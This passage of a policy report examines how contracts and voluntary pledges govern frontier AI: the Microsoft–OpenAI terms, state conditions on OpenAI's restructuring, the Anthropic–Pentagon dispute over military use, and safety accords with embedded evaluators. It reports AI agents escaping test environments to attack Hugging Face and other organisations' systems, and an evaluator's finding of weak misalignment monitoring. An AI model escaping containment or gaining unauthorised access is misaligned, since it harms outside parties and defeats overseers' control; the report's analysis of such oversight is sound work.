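If the panel had verified AGI at the end of 2026, the October terms would have cancelled all of this. Under the April terms, only the undisclosed cap can reduce it. The difference may matter in practice, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2026 that he expected to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. Microsoft gained a predictable income, and OpenAI gained the cap and the freedom to sell through Microsoft's competitors.

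### Dependence without exclusivity

OpenAI urgently wanted that freedom because of a planned deal with Amazon. In early 2026, Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, which planned to use two gigawatts of Amazon's own AI chips. Microsoft still had exclusive rights to host much of the traffic that other companies' software sends to OpenAI's models. It hinted that it might dispute the Amazon deal but did not sue, according to Directions on Microsoft, and the April amendment removed the conflict.

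The end of exclusivity has not yet reduced OpenAI's spending with Microsoft. Microsoft earned $24.1 billion from its arrangements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, an average of about $6 billion a quarter, according to its annual filing (Prior, 2026). 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) puts the figure for the quarter reported in October at $10 billion, nearly 11 per cent of Microsoft's revenue. Even if all $10 billion went on cloud services, OpenAI would need more than six years at that rate to spend the $250 billion it promised in 2025.

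Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner argues that companies can renegotiate legal rights but not technical dependence. Engineers tune a model and its training software to particular chips, so moving the work to another supplier takes a lot of effort and may make the model run less well. A developer can depend on a cloud company without giving it such broad rights. Amazon, for example, is a major investor in Anthropic and its main training partner, but has no comparable licence to Anthropic's technology. Anthropic also uses chips from Google and Nvidia, which limits its dependence on any one supplier.

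Microsoft has been reducing its own dependence on OpenAI, and by June 2026 it was building frontier models in-house (Sweezy, 2026, *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*). Its licence still gives it OpenAI's models until 2032, so it can compete with OpenAI while selling OpenAI's products.

### What the attorneys general required

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to put its business under a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would have become a separate charity with no control over the business. A state attorney general supervises charities on behalf of the people they are meant to help. Because OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represented "all of humanity" in her review of the restructuring, according to the Delaware Department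 of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI changed its plan in May 2025 after Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed it to.

Delaware set its conditions in a statement that it did not object to the restructuring. California signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, which the California Department of Justice (2025) published. The two sets of conditions are nearly the same, and these matter most for safety:

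| Condition | What OpenAI accepted | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit control | The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them | While the nonprofit holds a special class of shares, which its board may give up |
| Safety decisions | Directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits | Until the company changes its charter, which needs the nonprofit's approval while it holds those shares |
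| Safety and Security Committee | This committee of the nonprofit's board can require safeguards or stop a release, even if a model meets OpenAI's own risk limits | No end date, but OpenAI must tell California in advance of material changes |
| Committee chair | The chair sits only on the nonprofit's board but can attend all the company's board meetings | No end date |
| Another separate director | A second member of the nonprofit's board must stay off the company's board | Due within a year, with no minimum period of service |
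| Notice to the states | The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a new company mission or weaker rights for its shares | No end date |
| Meetings and reports | Senior company staff must be available to meet California's officials every quarter, and the company must report publicly each year on its mission | No end date |

California's memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing, but the control it protects is less durable, because the nonprofit's board could give up its special shares without California's consent. Doing so would probably count as a change of control, and the 21 days' notice would give the state time to object or go to court, but the memorandum doesn't give the state a veto.

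Shareholders have some power over the company's directors as well. Not For Private Gain notes that a two-thirds vote of shareholders can remove directors, though the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in a year. The nonprofit received 26 per cent of the shares and Microsoft about 27 per cent. If votes follow those stakes, the other owners need

66.7 ÷ (100 − 26) ≈ 90 per cent

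of the remaining shares to remove a director whom the nonprofit supports. Microsoft could prevent this by voting with the nonprofit, but nobody could do it without Microsoft.

The nonprofit also has a financial reason to favour growth, because it will receive additional shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this could influence the safety committee's decisions.

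### Who can enforce the conditions

The parties to California's memorandum agreed to take disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, but members of the public have no right to enforce the memorandum. Before it existed, California had already refused to let Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, sue the company in the state's name, according to the *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025) that OpenAI filed in Musk's lawsuit. Inside OpenAI, the nonprofit's board can replace the company's directors, and the safety committee can delay a model's release.

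When the restructuring went through, Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Some evidence has since come from Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. He testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice and had caused other delays by requesting more information, but he did not say which models were involved.

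The committee faced a harder test in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part, and that OpenAI staff had noticed agents exchanging messages as early as May. It is not public whether anyone told the committee. Under the conditions, the committee oversees model development as well as release, but its most explicit power is to stop a release, and these models were still in testing. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no sign that they had their own staff. The contract that gives the committee its approval rights is also secret.

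OpenAI met one deadline in September 2026 by appointing the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to the nonprofit's board but not the company's. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), by critics of the company, points out that nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sit on the company's board too.

No attorney general is known to have sued to enforce the 2025 conditions. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI and its nonprofit over the Hugging Face attack, in the same San Francisco court that the memorandum names. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the risky ones. The suit is separate from those that other states have brought over harm from chatbots. The cover of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for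 Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists claims under unfair competition and public nuisance law but none for breach of the memorandum.

Those laws may suit the case better because they apply to the company's conduct towards the public, while most of the memorandum concerns its internal structure. The memorandum does require OpenAI to keep the state informed about its operations, but California still resorted to subpoenas and says that OpenAI answered them mostly with material that was already public. OpenAI says that it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and that California has singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found.

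### Ordinary contracts or private rules?

Much of this looks like ordinary business. Microsoft and OpenAI signed their first terms when Microsoft was a giant and OpenAI a small lab, and they changed them as OpenAI grew and the two became competitors. Exclusivity might have shaped the whole market for AI, but they dropped it when it got in the way of a larger deal. Unlike American songwriters, who were stuck with the two-cent royalty, neither company is stuck with its old terms.

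But the companies were also settling questions that affect everyone else. The IPKat, a blog on intellectual property law, objected in March 2026 that Microsoft's rights depended on a technological event that a private panel would judge "with no public accountability". The old terms had left the nonprofit free to withhold AGI from the market. Under the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft's licence covers AGI until 2032. Not For Private Gain calls the loss of the nonprofit's right to govern the technology "poignant". The attorneys general could have made that right a condition of the restructuring but settled for the safety committee's powers.

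The ease of renegotiation therefore supports both views. The terms are not locked in for the two companies, but this also means they could drop a promise made for the public's benefit whenever it became inconvenient to both of them. The AGI clause was a poor safeguard, though. OpenAI stood to save money by declaring AGI, and Microsoft stood to lose money by accepting it, so neither had much reason to judge the question impartially. Removing the payments from the decision was probably an improvement, but the companies left the public with no equivalent protection.

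The states' conditions are closer to public rules, since elected officials negotiated them and a court can enforce California's. But they still depend on wording that OpenAI largely controls. Directors must put the mission first in safety decisions, but Gioino (2026) reports that OpenAI removed all mention of safety from its mission statement when it restructured. The remaining aim is that AGI should benefit all of humanity, and a director could argue that releasing a model early does that.

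### The four tests

The partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI has outlasted most of its original terms. Exclusivity and the AGI clause are gone, and the licence has a fixed end in 2032. Until April 2026 the terms limited where other businesses could buy OpenAI's models, but that effect has largely ended. The terms have not become an industry standard, as Anthropic's arrangement with Amazon shows, and no legislature has adopted them. The partnership clearly meets only the test of costly exit, because of the $250 billion commitment and the work of moving models to other chips. The dependence on cloud companies is more likely to last than any clause in the contract.

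The attorneys general's conditions are only a year old and have not yet outlasted the people who agreed to them. They already affect people who never signed them. Investors own part of a company whose directors must disregard profit in safety decisions, and customers have had to wait for a delayed model. But other AI developers have no similar duty, and the states could not easily impose one on them, because the states' power came from charity law and a company that was never a charity has no charitable assets to protect.

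OpenAI cannot leave California's memorandum without the state's agreement, but the nonprofit could still give up the shares on which its control depends. A stock market listing, which OpenAI reportedly plans for 2027 or sooner, will test the nonprofit's commitment to keeping them, because new shareholders may press for ordinary control over the board. If the listing leaves the nonprofit's powers intact and investors buy shares on those terms, those powers will be harder to remove later.

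## Military use of AI set by contract

Delaware and California could set conditions for OpenAI because the law gives them power over charities. A government that buys AI can set terms as a customer, and the supplier can ask for terms of its own. In 2026 Anthropic and the US Defense Department disagreed over whether a supplier may prohibit legal military uses. Two courts have since reached opposite results. The department has ordered its officials to put a standard clause in every AI contract, and that clause could outlast the dispute.

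### The two uses Anthropic excluded

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year prototype agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the terms for military use of Claude. They allowed some uses that Anthropic forbids to the public, such as offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a person deciding that it should.

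Anthropic gave a different reason for each exclusion. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to run weapons by itself. On surveillance, it argued that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible.

These limits were only promises by the customer. Anthropic could not read the department's prompts, or change or shut down a model once the department had it.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, made the request general policy. In a memo on AI strategy, he gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" wording in every contract through which the department buys AI. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) reports that he also told them to use models without usage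 policies that might limit lawful military applications.

### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised them. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, Hegseth would either designate the company a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply essential goods, to get Claude without the restrictions.

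The law Hegseth first cited defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Designating a supplier as such a risk lets the department keep it out of those systems. No American company had previously received the designation, according to *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, an entry in Clearinghouse's database of US litigation.

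Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military. In early March the department made the designation formal under two laws.

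Anthropic estimated that these measures, if fully enforced, would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Even a loss of $2 billion would be ten times the most it could have earned from the prototype agreement. Any supplier thinking of refusing a similar demand would have to consider the potential loss of revenue beyond the contract itself.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged one designation in California and the other in Washington. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August 2026 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond before designating it. She also held that Anthropic did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk.

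The government changed its reasons during the case. It first argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. When the evidence showed that Anthropic could not do this, the government argued instead that the company might supply a "poisoned" update, although the department and its cloud providers test each new model before using it. Lin concluded that the only reason specific to Anthropic was a lack of trust, based mainly on the company's criticism. She also pointed to an email from Emil Michael, the under secretary who had called Anthropic hostile in the memo that justified the designation. The day after the designation became final, Michael wrote to Amodei about a new contract and said "we are very close here".

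Lin set aside the designation, Hegseth's order to contractors, and several agencies' steps to carry out Trump's ban. She left the department free to buy its AI from another supplier.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found it reasonable to designate a company that would not let its products be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and rejected the retaliation claim, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

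That could happen without anybody at Anthropic intervening, because training can lead a model to refuse a request. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. But any supplier's model might refuse something. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other models whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

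The two courts applied different laws and differed on how far to defer to the government. Lin looked for evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its model and found none. The Washington majority held that balancing the risks of a new technology was the Secretary's job, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition.

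On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. In the California case, the government's appeal against an earlier, temporary order was still open in October, after a long pause to wait for the Washington ruling.

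### OpenAI's limits, clause by clause

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department a few hours after Hegseth announced the designation. The two sides had negotiated it in a few days, and Sam Altman later admitted it was "rushed". Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic, some users boycotted OpenAI, and on 2 March Altman announced amendments. OpenAI disclosed only parts of the text. Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, compared those parts with what Anthropic had wanted.

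| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's agreement, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A usage policy with listed exclusions | Any lawful use |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | Limits set by existing law and the department's own policy |
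| Technical control | None once the department has the model | OpenAI runs the model in the cloud and can monitor and filter its use |

OpenAI's surveillance clause opens with the words "consistent with applicable laws", which may limit its ban to surveillance that is already illegal. Suppose the department buys the location records of millions of phones from a data broker and asks a model to work out where each owner lives, works and worships. An unqualified ban on mass surveillance of Americans would cover this even if the purchase were legal. Under OpenAI's wording, the government could argue that the law lets it buy and analyse the records, so the clause does not forbid it. Tillipman thinks this is the likelier reading, though the words could also just add legal support to a separate ban.

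Both kinds of limit need interpreting. Anthropic's "mass" has no exact threshold, and the parties could argue about how much human involvement stops a weapon from being autonomous. But those would be disputes over contract wording, on which the supplier's view counts as much as the customer's. A limit that refers to surveillance law depends on what that law means, and the department's lawyers interpret it first, often in secret.

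OpenAI says its agreement refers to laws and policies "as they exist today". If this works as intended, the department could not loosen the limit on autonomous weapons by rewriting its own policy, but it could still reinterpret the old one.

The word "intentionally" narrows the ban further. The ban forbids the department from deliberately using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, but it might not cover surveillance that results from some other task. Suppose an analyst asks the system for everyone in contact with a foreign suspect, and the answer includes detailed profiles of 300 Americans. The department could say that it was investigating the suspect and that the profiles were a by-product. Without "intentionally", it would have to defend the profiles themselves. Tillipman suggests closing the gap by defining domestic surveillance to include foreseeable by-products, or by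 requiring special handling whenever they appear.

OpenAI says the department confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, will not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. This limit is easier to check than one based on the purpose of a request, because it depends on who is using the model.

OpenAI also has a technical safeguard that Anthropic lacked. It runs the model itself, checks requests with automated filters and keeps security-cleared staff involved. The government's main complaint against Anthropic therefore looks odd, because OpenAI, not Anthropic, could block a request during an operation. Nobody outside the two organisations knows which term would prevail if OpenAI's filters blocked a lawful request. Hegseth's memo suggests that the department would want the filter removed. Altman told staff he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough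 for the government to work with it "even if our safety stack annoys them".

### What a supplier can do about a breach

If the department did break one of these limits, the supplier's options would depend on the type of contract.

| Type of contract | Rules for disputes | What the supplier can usually do |
|---|---|---|
| Standard federal contract | The Federal Acquisition Regulation and a law on contract disputes | Keep working and claim money afterwards |
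| "Other transaction" agreement, such as Anthropic's prototype agreement | Whatever the parties negotiated | Only what the agreement provides |
| Sale through another contractor | Spread over several contracts | Rely mainly on its contract with the other company |

Under a standard contract, the government can order changes or end the work when it likes, but the supplier gets some protection in return. Agreements known as "other transactions" leave out most of the standard rules so that the government can buy new technology quickly, so a company that does not negotiate a disputes procedure may not have one. Claude reached classified networks through Palantir, a defence software company, so some of the terms on its use were in a contract that the government was not party to. OpenAI referred to its arrangement as an "agreement", a "contract" and a "deal", but did not say which type it was.

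The supplier has no quick way to stop a particular use under any of these contracts. A claim may take months or years, and ending the contract withdraws the model from every user after the disputed use has happened. In wartime, the supplier may not be able to withdraw the model at all. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that commanders in the Iran campaign depended on Claude so heavily that the administration would use its legal powers to keep it until a replacement was ready.

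### Who should decide

The government argues that voters choose the President, who commands the armed forces, while nobody elected Anthropic's executives, and that a soldier should not have to wonder whether a company approves of a lawful order. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits, which would be impractical during a battle. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the conservative America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that courts can review national security decisions but says Lin underestimated the uncertainty when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of something the military relies on. Government lawyers added at a July hearing that AI models are too large and opaque to inspect the way hardware can be inspected,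 according to the Associated Press (2026).

Amodei agreed that the department, not a private company, makes military decisions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any say in operations beyond its two exclusions. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer told the Washington court that the government could choose not to buy a model that didn't meet its needs.

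The government's argument is stronger on surveillance than on weapons. Anthropic has no special authority to decide whether a lawful kind of surveillance is acceptable, because that is a political question. But whether Claude can reliably tell a soldier from a civilian is partly a technical question, and Anthropic may know the answer better than the department does. A supplier that thinks its product will fail at a task has good reason to refuse to sell it for that task. This supports letting Anthropic walk away, but it does not give Anthropic a right to the department's business on its own terms.

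Tillipman objects to both sides' approach. Procurement rules are designed for buying things, and contracts bind only those who sign them. Officials and executives negotiate the terms in private and can change them quickly, as OpenAI did over a weekend of public anger. She thinks Congress and the courts should settle questions about domestic surveillance, lethal targeting and intelligence oversight. An elected administration is only one part of an elected government, and "any lawful use" leaves the administration to interpret laws that Congress mostly wrote before such models existed. But legislation would be slower, and the department was already using Claude in a war.

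### How far the clause has spread

OpenAI is the clearest example of a company that accepted "any lawful use". Hegseth said that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns, which suggests that they would accept the term too, though it doesn't show that they signed a contract with it. Altman expected at least one competitor, probably Elon Musk's xAI, to offer the department whatever it wanted. Anthropic had given up most of its restrictions before the talks failed.

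The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for civilian agencies, has proposed a similar rule for those agencies. Its clause, still a draft in March 2026, would require AI systems to allow any lawful government purpose. It would also forbid the systems to refuse to produce data or analysis because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". Because the clause would cover the behaviour of the models as well as the wording of contracts, a refusal like the one at the public health agency could put the supplier in breach. Developers that did not want to maintain a separate version for the government might have to loosen restrictions on the model they sell to everyone.

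The lawsuits are unlikely to stop this, because they concern the punishment for refusing the clause, not the government's right to ask for it. Even if Anthropic wins every appeal, the department can still insist on "any lawful use" and buy only from companies that agree.

### The four tests

Anthropic's two exclusions do badly on the tests. They were accepted terms of military work for less than two years, and neither the department nor Congress has adopted them for other suppliers.

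The "any lawful use" clause is less than a year old, so it has not outlived the people who wrote it. It could, because the wording would stay in each signed contract until somebody changed it, even though a future Secretary could withdraw the memo in a day.

The dispute has already affected companies that were not party to the contract. After the September ruling, lawyers advised military contractors to consider giving up Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that American companies now risk punishment if they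 refuse the department's demands, Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports.

The clause has a better chance than most private terms of passing the third test, because the memo orders officials to copy it. The firm evidence so far is one major agreement and the draft for civilian agencies. No statute requires the wording, and neither court had to decide whether it is a good rule.

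Abandoning the clause would be much harder for suppliers than for the government. A supplier that rejects it could lose the department's business and, while the Washington ruling stands, could also face a designation. The government could easily change the words, but any administration that did so would give up its own freedom to act. Suppliers that had adapted their models to the clause would have little reason to press for a change, and the people the old limits protected are not parties to the contracts.

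## Safety testing and audits by agreement

The Defense Department's contracts govern what one customer does with a model it already has. Before that point, outsiders have examined models mostly because developers promised to let them. Since 2023 the leading developers have promised several governments that they will test their models, let outsiders test them and hold back any that prove too dangerous. California, New York and the European Union have turned some of these promises into law, while the US federal government has mostly replaced them with new promises.

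### From testing promises to a review window

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments, listed in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). They agreed to test models before release, partly with independent experts, to protect the models' weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft, and to report publicly on what their systems could and could not do. Other commitments included sharing information about risks and labelling AI-generated content. In a longer text published on the day of the announcement, the companies said they meant to keep the commitments until regulation covered substantially the same issues. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

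In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that, according to the White House (2024), built on the commitments. CGTN (2026) reports that the order required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, so the requirement lasted less than 15 months.

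In May 2024 sixteen organisations, including Samsung and China's Zhipu, signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The text repeats all eight of the White House commitments as "current best practices" and adds a more demanding commitment to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, stating the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable. If a company could not keep the risks below that level, it would not develop or release the model. The companies set their own levels, though, and could change their approach if they explained why in public. By late 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks, including some that had not signed in Seoul.

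Government testers also got access by agreement. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute examine major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) but kept the testing. According to OpenAI, CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in 2025 in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. EY reports that CAISI announced agreements with several more leading developers on 5 May 2026.

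The executive order of June 2026 extended this approach by asking developers to give the government access to powerful new models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft proposed 90 days, but Trump put off signing it after objections from industry and from his former AI adviser, David Sacks, according to PPC Land. Fortune (2026) reports that he cancelled a signing event with technology executives because he did not want to get in the way of America's lead, and later signed the shorter version without a ceremony. The review is voluntary, so companies can skip it or release a model early without breaking any rule.

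The order left the details to a framework, which the administration finished in August. An official confirmed that the framework was finished but did not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Without the text, nobody outside the process can check whether a company has followed the framework.

### The September accord

By then the main worry was what models did inside the companies. Besides OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems from test environments, and Meta had disclosed a testing incident of its own. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. ("Super intelligence" is the term he ordered federal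 agencies to use that day in place of "artificial intelligence".)

The accord sets out four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats and should stop models from gaining access to other systems in unintended ways.
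2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The 2023 commitments were mainly about testing models, whereas the accord is mainly about checking companies. A tester might ask whether a model can break into a server, while an auditor would ask whether anyone would notice and whether an alert would reach someone with the authority to stop it. The auditor's questions are more relevant to the recent failures. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes that on the day of the signing the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before their models began attacking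 outside systems.

Listed American companies use a similar structure for their accounts, with internal controls, internal and external auditors and an audit committee of the board. Since 2002 federal law has backed that system with criminal penalties for executives who knowingly certify false accounts, and a public body inspects the auditors. The AI accord has no equivalent penalties or inspections, and the companies choose their own evaluators. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce the commitments, whereas AT&T's Kingsbury letter of 1913 was backed by the threat of a lawsuit.

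House Speaker Mike Johnson had spoken of "consequences" for companies that fell short, according to Gold and Talcott's *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (2026), but the accord contains none. A regulator might still find a way to punish a broken promise. From the late 1990s, the Federal Trade Commission treated companies that broke their own privacy policies as deceiving customers, even though no general law required them to have a policy. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, but not the Federal Trade Commission.

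People who welcomed the accord disagreed about how much it achieved. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both called it a start. Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu took to mean that Sacks thought the job was done. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, described the accord as a positive step towards self-regulation that left other questions open. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. A poll taken about a week earlier found that 73 per cent of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm (cited in The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*,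 2026).

A few days after the signing, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The vice-president and the treasury secretary are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). In early December, several of the same companies, along with Microsoft, accepted ten more principles after a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). The clearest progress on the accord itself has been on its third layer, outside evaluation.

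### Who the embedded evaluators answer to

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor whose access to an AI company is similar to that of its own staff. Amodei committed Anthropic to the idea in a September 2026 essay and compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published eleven days before the accord, explains that embedded evaluators, unlike ordinary testers, can watch a model take shape during training, follow the decisions about its release and talk to employees. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what they should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay them.

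Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) linked the company's arrangement with METR to the accord. Six METR staff have Anthropic equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own conclusions, which Anthropic cannot veto, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

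OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). It had reached agreements with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; Transluce, which builds tools for examining model behaviour; and Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication.

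No federal law requires either company to admit these people, so their access depends on agreements with the companies. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because Anthropic can take back any authority it gives, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. Gyges also thinks METR is too small and too close to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed ties that might require an accountant to give up an audit: some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees.

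Independent evaluators are hard to find elsewhere too. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR took no payment for its recent work with Anthropic except free use of the company's models. Accenture, a consulting firm with far more staff, also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI. It and Anthropic each expect to spend at least $1 billion on evaluation over five years. That would solve the staff shortage, but it would give Accenture a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it examines.

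The bank comparison does favour METR in one respect. Bank examiners' findings are normally confidential, whereas METR tells the public what it concluded.

### What METR found

METR has published several critical findings about Anthropic. Its October 2026 review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the company's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. It gave much less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version suggested to METR that the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence implied. The accord's third layer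 should find this kind of fault, which nobody could have found from the published report.

Another assessment measured how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks on it between August and October, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. Their effort equalled about two and a half full-time people:

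2.5 people × 11 weeks = 27.5 weeks,

or roughly half a year of one person's work. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

Anthropic's public risk report in August had said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR could also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in that version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from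 automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. That is a serious reason, since a report on dangerous acceleration would defeat its purpose if it accelerated everyone else, but the redactions leave readers unable to check the central estimate. METR partly addressed this by negotiating the right to disclose when Anthropic had redacted information and whether a conclusion depended on it, and by listing the important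 evidence it could not discuss.

This access has produced information, including some that embarrassed the company granting it, but it has not shown that an evaluator can make a company change anything. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests also matter. Another evaluator could not repeat METR's estimate without being given access too.

### Which promises became law

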